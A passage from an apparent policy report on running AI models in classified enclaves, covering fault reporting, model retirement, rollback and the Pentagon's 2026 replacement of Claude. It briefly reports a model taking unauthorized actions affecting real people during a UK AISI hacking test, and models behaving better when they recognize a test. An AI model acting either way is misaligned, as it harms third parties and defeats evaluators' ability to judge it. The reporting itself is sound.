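
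### Substitutes for telemetry

A developer's employees could read logs inside the enclave if they had clearances and the agency's permission. OpenAI says cleared researchers will be involved in its classified deployment, which could let the company see much more than Anthropic can. Clearance alone is not enough, since Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance and still cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Cleared engineers also can't take the logs back to the colleagues who train the next model, so they can describe faults only in general terms. And a few people cannot read everything that tens of thousands of users write.

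An agency can remove the classified details from a fault report and send the rest to the developer. This works well for refusals and software crashes, but badly when the classified details caused the fault. For example, a model might miss a contradiction because two field reports spell the same village differently. If a security officer replaces both spellings with "Location A", the developer will receive an example that the model handles correctly.

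Government testers can find serious faults that the developer has missed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute reported this on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own study of the transcripts 80 days later. Anthropic could do that study because it could read what the model had done. If the Pentagon found a similar fault on a classified network, it might be able to tell the developer only that something had gone wrong.

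Tests also may not reflect how a model behaves in use. Models sometimes recognize a test and behave better than they otherwise would, and Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that this may be more common than it believes. Pentagon evaluators have an advantage because they can use prompts from real past work, which a model would find harder to recognize as a test. But at a hearing in July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If they are right, monitoring models in use is even more important. The Pentagon has to do this itself for Claude Gov, because it doesn't let Anthropic do it.

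An agency could write fictional field reports that resemble its classified ones in length, style and difficulty, and give them to the developer, which could test every new model on them at its own offices. But it is hard to know which features of the real reports to copy. If nobody has noticed that different spellings of a name cause errors, the fictional reports will probably spell every name consistently.

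The agency can check for this by running the same model on both sets. If the model misses 5% of the contradictions in the fictional reports and 12% in the real ones, the real reports must be harder in some way, and the agency can revise the fictional set until the two figures are close. The agency might also be able to tell the developer both percentages without revealing anything about the reports.

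Under GSA's contract clause and the proposed Banks–Gillibrand bill, companies must report incidents to the government. Neither, as publicly described, requires an agency to tell a developer when its model fails. For a model in an enclave, a company would have to base the bill's regular certifications mostly on its commercial versions and whatever the agency had told it. A contract could fill this gap by requiring the agency to report serious faults to the developer within a fixed time, in a form its security staff had cleared. It could also let the agency delay a report until an operation ended.

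## Retirement, rollback and replacement

A developer can act on a fault report only if it still supports the version concerned, and commercial AI models are retired quickly. Microsoft normally withdraws an OpenAI model from its cloud 18 months after launch. A copy in an enclave can keep running long after that, but with less and less outside support.

### Retirement dates

On a commercial service, the provider retires a model by taking it off its servers and rejecting requests for it. The provider usually closes the model to new customers first and gives existing ones time to switch to another model.

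Under Microsoft's published policy for Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government work, new customers can't adopt a model that has been on the commercial cloud for 12 months. Microsoft notifies existing customers at least 60 days before it retires a model and again at least 30 days before. They can try the replacement on the commercial cloud for about 90 days before the old model is retired, but on the government cloud for only about 30.

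That is tight for an agency. In the earlier example of a fix, testing took 21 days and approval took 14, a total of 35, so the old model would stop five days before an official approved its successor. The agency could start testing on the commercial cloud instead, if its test questions aren't too sensitive to put there. Microsoft upgrades some deployments automatically at retirement, which keeps the service running but may leave an application using a new model without having been retested. Customers with reserved capacity have to switch models themselves.

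Amazon changed its model retirement rules in September 2026. For models launched since then, AWS's *Model lifecycle* promises most customers six months' notice, but only 45 days for some models. Older models remain available for at least 12 months, with at least six months' notice before retirement, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, though the developer may raise the price during the last three months. Under both policies, requests fail after the end date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Google's commercial cloud also gives each Gemini model a retirement date, which in 2025 was usually about a year after release.

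The cloud provider's retirement date for a model can differ from the developer's, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*. The date can also differ between clouds run by the same provider.

| Model and provider | Commercial cloud in the US | Unclassified government cloud |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Microsoft | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
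| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Amazon | 8 April 2027 | No date listed |

Microsoft's policy is to retire models on the same date in its commercial and government clouds, but it gave government customers an extra year of GPT-4.1 in its May 2026 schedule. The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 was the designated replacement for GPT-4o, which was due to leave the government cloud on 1 October. If GPT-4.1 had retired there on the commercial date, agencies that had just moved to it would have had to move again 13 days later.

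None of these dates clearly applies to classified clouds. Amazon's list covers its two GovCloud regions, which are unclassified, but no Secret or Top Secret region. Microsoft's May schedule for Azure Government doesn't include GPT-5.2, which the company had offered to classified customers in January, so the schedule probably doesn't cover the classified clouds either. Agencies using those clouds may have longer support under private terms, or the same dates as everyone else.

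### Copies that outlive support

Model weights do not expire, so a deployed model will keep producing the same answers whatever its developer announces. Anthropic cannot shut down a Claude model deployed in an air-gapped enclave, so retiring the public version has no direct effect there.

An agency may not control how long it can keep using its copy of a model. In an isolated cloud region, the provider runs the servers and could retire the model on its own schedule. A licence could also expire, leaving the agency without permission to use a model that still works. An agency that owns its hardware has the most freedom to keep running a model.

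When a developer retires a model version, its engineers stop making classifiers and prompts for that version and stop testing it against newly discovered attacks. The people who trained it move to other projects or companies. If the agency then reports that the model confuses two villages with similar names, there may be nobody left who remembers how it was trained to read place names.

The developer may also have no running copy of the model to reproduce the fault on. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, which would let it reload an old one. Claude Gov was never released to the public, so it is unclear whether the promise covers it.

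While Microsoft supports a model, it patches security flaws in the software that runs the model without changing the model's answers. But later versions of serving software may drop support for an old model's design, so an agency that installs the latest security patch could be unable to load its model. The agency would then have to choose between keeping software with a known security flaw and losing the model.

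Public users stop finding faults in a model version once they lose access to it. Attackers may remain interested in it, because an attack that works on one model often works on related models. An unsupported copy may be acceptable for sorting old documents that staff will check anyway, but it is a poor choice for an agent that reads enemy material and can act on what it reads.

### Rolling back

The main reason to keep an old copy of a model is rollback, which means returning to that version if a new one proves faulty. Agencies have not published an account of a rollback on a classified network, but the steps are much the same on any system.

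Suppose an integrator moves the analyst's application to a new model on Monday, and by Thursday the analyst and her colleagues have found that the model invents contradictions between field reports. The operator stops sending it new questions, loads the old weights, and restores the serving software and system prompt that went with them. Staff run saved questions to check that the old behaviour is back, then reconnect the users and keep the faulty version for investigation.

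| What the rollback needs | How it can fail | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The old weights | Someone deleted them to free storage, or the file is damaged | Keep a copy on the high side and check its hash regularly |
| Matching serving software and prompts | A patch removed support for the old model, or the integrator overwrote the prompt | Archive the whole set together |
| Spare chips | The new model occupies all of them | Hold some back until the new version has proved itself |
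| A valid authorization | The official's approval of the old version has lapsed, or covers only the new one | Approve the return in advance, with an end date |
| Applications that work with the old version | Developers have already changed them to suit the new one | Keep the earlier application too |

A single failure can block the whole rollback. If each of the five has a 90% chance of being in order, and the chances are independent, the rollback works first time with a probability of:

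0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

An agency can raise that figure a great deal by rehearsing the rollback before each upgrade. It will then find any missing prompt or lapsed approval before it has to roll back for real.

Keeping an old model ready to run takes far more hardware than storing its weights. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit on one portable drive, but a single running copy would occupy 13 H100 chips. An agency short of chips could keep the old model on disk and accept an hour or two without service while it swaps the models. For targeting or warning systems, that outage might be worse than the fault that prompted the rollback, so the case for a running spare is strongest there.

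Rolling back also restores the old version's faults, including any weakness in its safeguards that prompted the upgrade. The authorizing official may reasonably allow the old model to summarize reports but not to act as an agent with access to other systems.

Data can also tie an application to the new version. Many document search systems use an embedding model, a smaller model that turns each passage into a list of numbers so the system can find passages with similar meanings. Lists from different embedding models aren't comparable. If the upgrade replaced this model too, the agency needs the old search index to roll back, or it has to process every document again, which could take days for a large archive.

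A gradual release makes a full rollback less likely. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarizes Microsoft's advice to send a new model a small share of real work first, because tests on saved questions can miss problems that appear in use. In Microsoft's worked example, the old and new models end up sharing the work permanently. That arrangement suits an enclave well, but the old model would still eventually lose support.

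### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is the largest public case of replacing a frontier model on classified networks. Trump's order of 27 February gave the department six months to remove it. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ban also covered defence contractors' work for the department, and officials were to remove Anthropic from the lists and marketplaces through which the Pentagon buys technology.

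Some civilian agencies acted much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. An agency whose staff mainly use a chatbot can cut off access with a firewall rule, and the staff can go back to working without one, so the agency can stop using a model without replacing it.

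US Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and could not issue a weapon command. A sudden shutdown would still have taken away a tool that targeting staff were relying on.

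On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected that just starting to move operations in Iran off Anthropic's products would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

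Emil Michael gave the fullest public account on 10 September. He estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved and expected the rest to move by the end of the month. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven had switched by about 10 July, about four months after the removal order. It was probably among the first systems to move because it mattered most and had a single integrator with strong reasons to hurry.

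The rest took longer than planned. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report, had already given the 90% figure on 26 August, so little progress was visible in the two weeks before Michael spoke. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was 34 days after the deadline, although the last use may have been somewhat earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story, attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems and put its length at about two months, which doesn't fit the dates.

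Nobody has explained whether the 90% was a share of systems, users or questions. If it was a share of questions, and Maven accounted for most of them, the department could have moved 90% of its use while dozens of small applications still depended on Claude. Those applications would be slow to move because each has its own developers and approvals, and few people are in a hurry to fix it.

Anthropic had little power to obstruct any of this, and it promised in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* to work for a smooth transition. Trump nevertheless threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Anthropic's engineers could have helped identify which of Claude's behaviors each application depended on. It is not publicly known whether they did so or supplied any new version during the six months.

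Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September. A ruling for Anthropic would not by itself have put Claude back into Maven, because by then a return would have required another migration, with new tests and approvals. Amazon still added Claude Sonnet 5 to its unclassified GovCloud in July, months after Trump's order, according to AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026). Contractors and other customers also use GovCloud, so this doesn't establish that federal agencies were using the model.

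### What the change cost

The Pentagon has not published the cost of the migration. Staff time was probably the largest part, and most of that would have gone on testing. Suppose 40 applications each have 200 saved questions, the department considers three replacement models, and an expert needs ten minutes to judge an answer:

40 × 200 × 3 = 24,000 answers

24,000 × 10 minutes = 4,000 hours

That is about two years of work for one expert, not counting time spent repairing prompts or repeating failed tests. Automated marking would reduce the work, but mostly for questions with simple answers.

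Kane and Chaudhry argue that when the Pentagon went from one cleared supplier to eight in May, it did not add evaluators, equipment or lawyers to match. If they are right, the Pentagon was replacing a model whose faults it had been learning about for a year or more with models it had less capacity to study. Officials would then have known less about the replacements when they started using them, though that doesn't make the replacements worse.

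As with any new version, users also have to relearn where the tool goes wrong. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Kahn was most concerned about the early stages of the switch. According to the article, the heaviest users would likely have the hardest time because they had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude.

Public accounts of how users found the new models are few and mixed. Some officials told Vincent about using the unclassified GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT and Grok had just arrived. One used it wherever possible and made staff run their work through AI before presenting it. The official who worked much faster at home with Claude blamed the platform's missing connections. Michael reported second-hand that Maven users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok the fastest, and added that each suits different missions. Speed is an especially poor way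 to compare models across an air gap, because it depends on how many chips each model has and how many people are using it. A fair comparison would give the same analysts the same reports on the same hardware, and would count errors as well as preferences.

### The lesson about one model

Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". His "number one idea" was to have several models, because the leading company can change every month or even every week.

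Relying on one supplier is risky because a department has to accept that supplier's faults, prices and terms, or spend months replacing it. A second model also gives the department an alternative if the first model's new version is faulty and the rollback fails.

A contract with a second company doesn't by itself let the department switch models quickly. If ChatGPT is already installed on the network and the analyst's application has passed its tests with it, the integrator might switch in an afternoon. If the second model exists only in a signed agreement, the department still has to deliver, install, test and approve it. Keeping a second model ready means testing both models at every update and reserving chips for both, which is affordable for a few critical applications but probably wasteful for the rest.

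Several developers can also depend on the same few companies. A failure in Palantir's software or one cloud region would affect any model running on it, whether Claude, ChatGPT or Grok.

### Moving an application to another model

An operator can load a different weights file and point the application at it within minutes, so a source close to Palantir was right about the weights when they told Scientific American in March that "it's simple to swap out the models". After the swap, however, the application may give wrong results without any error message.

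Microsoft warns in its migration advice, as summarized by The AI Wire, that a new model can silently change the format of answers and the way it uses tools. Suppose an application sorts field reports by date, and the old model always wrote the fifth of April as 05/04 but the new one writes 04/05. The program reads this as the fourth of May and puts the report in the wrong place without raising an error, so the analyst sees a false contradiction in timing.

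Prompts also need to be revised. An instruction such as "do not speculate" might have restrained an overconfident model but could make a more cautious one refuse to identify any contradiction. The replacement may also accept less text at once, in which case the application has to split the forty reports across several questions.

Replacing a model is harder when it uses tools. To search an archive, a model writes a request in a set format, and the application runs it and returns the results. Models differ in how they write these requests, how often they make them and what they do when one fails. A model that retries after every failure could run the same slow search fifty times and delay everyone else.

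A test set that the agency built from the old model's mistakes may cover few of the new model's. Evaluators should keep the old questions for comparison and add new ones, ideally from the first weeks of cautious use of the new model.

Modular design reduces some of this work, usually by putting a gateway between the applications and the models. Every application sends its requests to the gateway in one standard form, and the gateway translates them for whichever model is behind it. If 40 applications switch to a new supplier's model, engineers write one translation instead of 40. The gateway can also check user permissions, keep logs and reject answers in the wrong format, which would catch some errors like the one with the dates.

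The saving is smaller than it sounds, because connecting the model is only part of the job. Suppose that for one application, connection takes 10 days, prompt changes 5, testing 15 and approval 10:

10 + 5 + 15 + 10 = 40 days

If a gateway reduces the time needed to connect a new model to one day, the total falls to 31 days. The other 30 days depend on how the new model behaves, and no interface makes two models behave alike. A common interface may also offer only the features that every model has, so an application could lose the ability that led its developers to choose a particular model.

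Hegseth's preference for replaceable parts is still sensible, and an agency should extend it beyond software. Keeping saved questions, expected answers and the reason for each line of the prompt with every application would probably save more time than the gateway, because a new team could test a replacement without first working out what the old one was supposed to do.

### What happens to the old weights

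It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has deleted Claude's weights, or whether a contract requires it to. The chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from systems and networks. A component could comply by erasing every file, or perhaps by uninstalling the application and leaving a copy of the weights in a backup. The known terms of the OpenAI and Google agreements cover permitted uses, safeguards and termination, but not whether the weights must be deleted.

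A useful contract clause would list where to search for copies of the weights, require their destruction and have an official certify the result. Requiring the customer to return the weights wouldn't be enough, because copies could remain on the servers, in backups and test systems, and at the transfer point where the file came in. Drives that have been connected to a classified network also usually have to stay under classified controls, so the government can't simply send them back to the developer.

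Disposing of model weights is easier if the operator stores them only in encrypted form, because destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted files useless at once, including forgotten ones. The developer can't look inside the enclave, so it still has to trust the certificate of destruction, though it could ask for a cleared employee to witness the work.

If an agency fine-tunes a model on secret reports, someone with the right prompts may be able to extract parts of those reports from it. The agency could not return the fine-tuned weights even if the developer owned them, so the contract should provide for destroying them inside the enclave.

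Developers have a strong interest in deleting retired weights, which are among their most valuable property, because a spy or an insider could steal a forgotten copy from an old server. The government's interest in keeping a copy is strongest where the model has influenced decisions about the use of force. An investigator examining one of the 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran might need to give Claude the same reports again and see what it recommends. That requires the same weights, prompt, serving software and settings. Another version could give a different answer, which would not show what the targeting staff saw.

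An encrypted archive could meet both interests if nobody may use it for ordinary work and an office outside the chain of command that used the model holds the key. The contract could allow investigators to run the copy for a fixed number of years and then require its destruction. The parties should agree on this before delivery, because once a supplier and the Pentagon are in court, they have little reason to trust each other with the only key.
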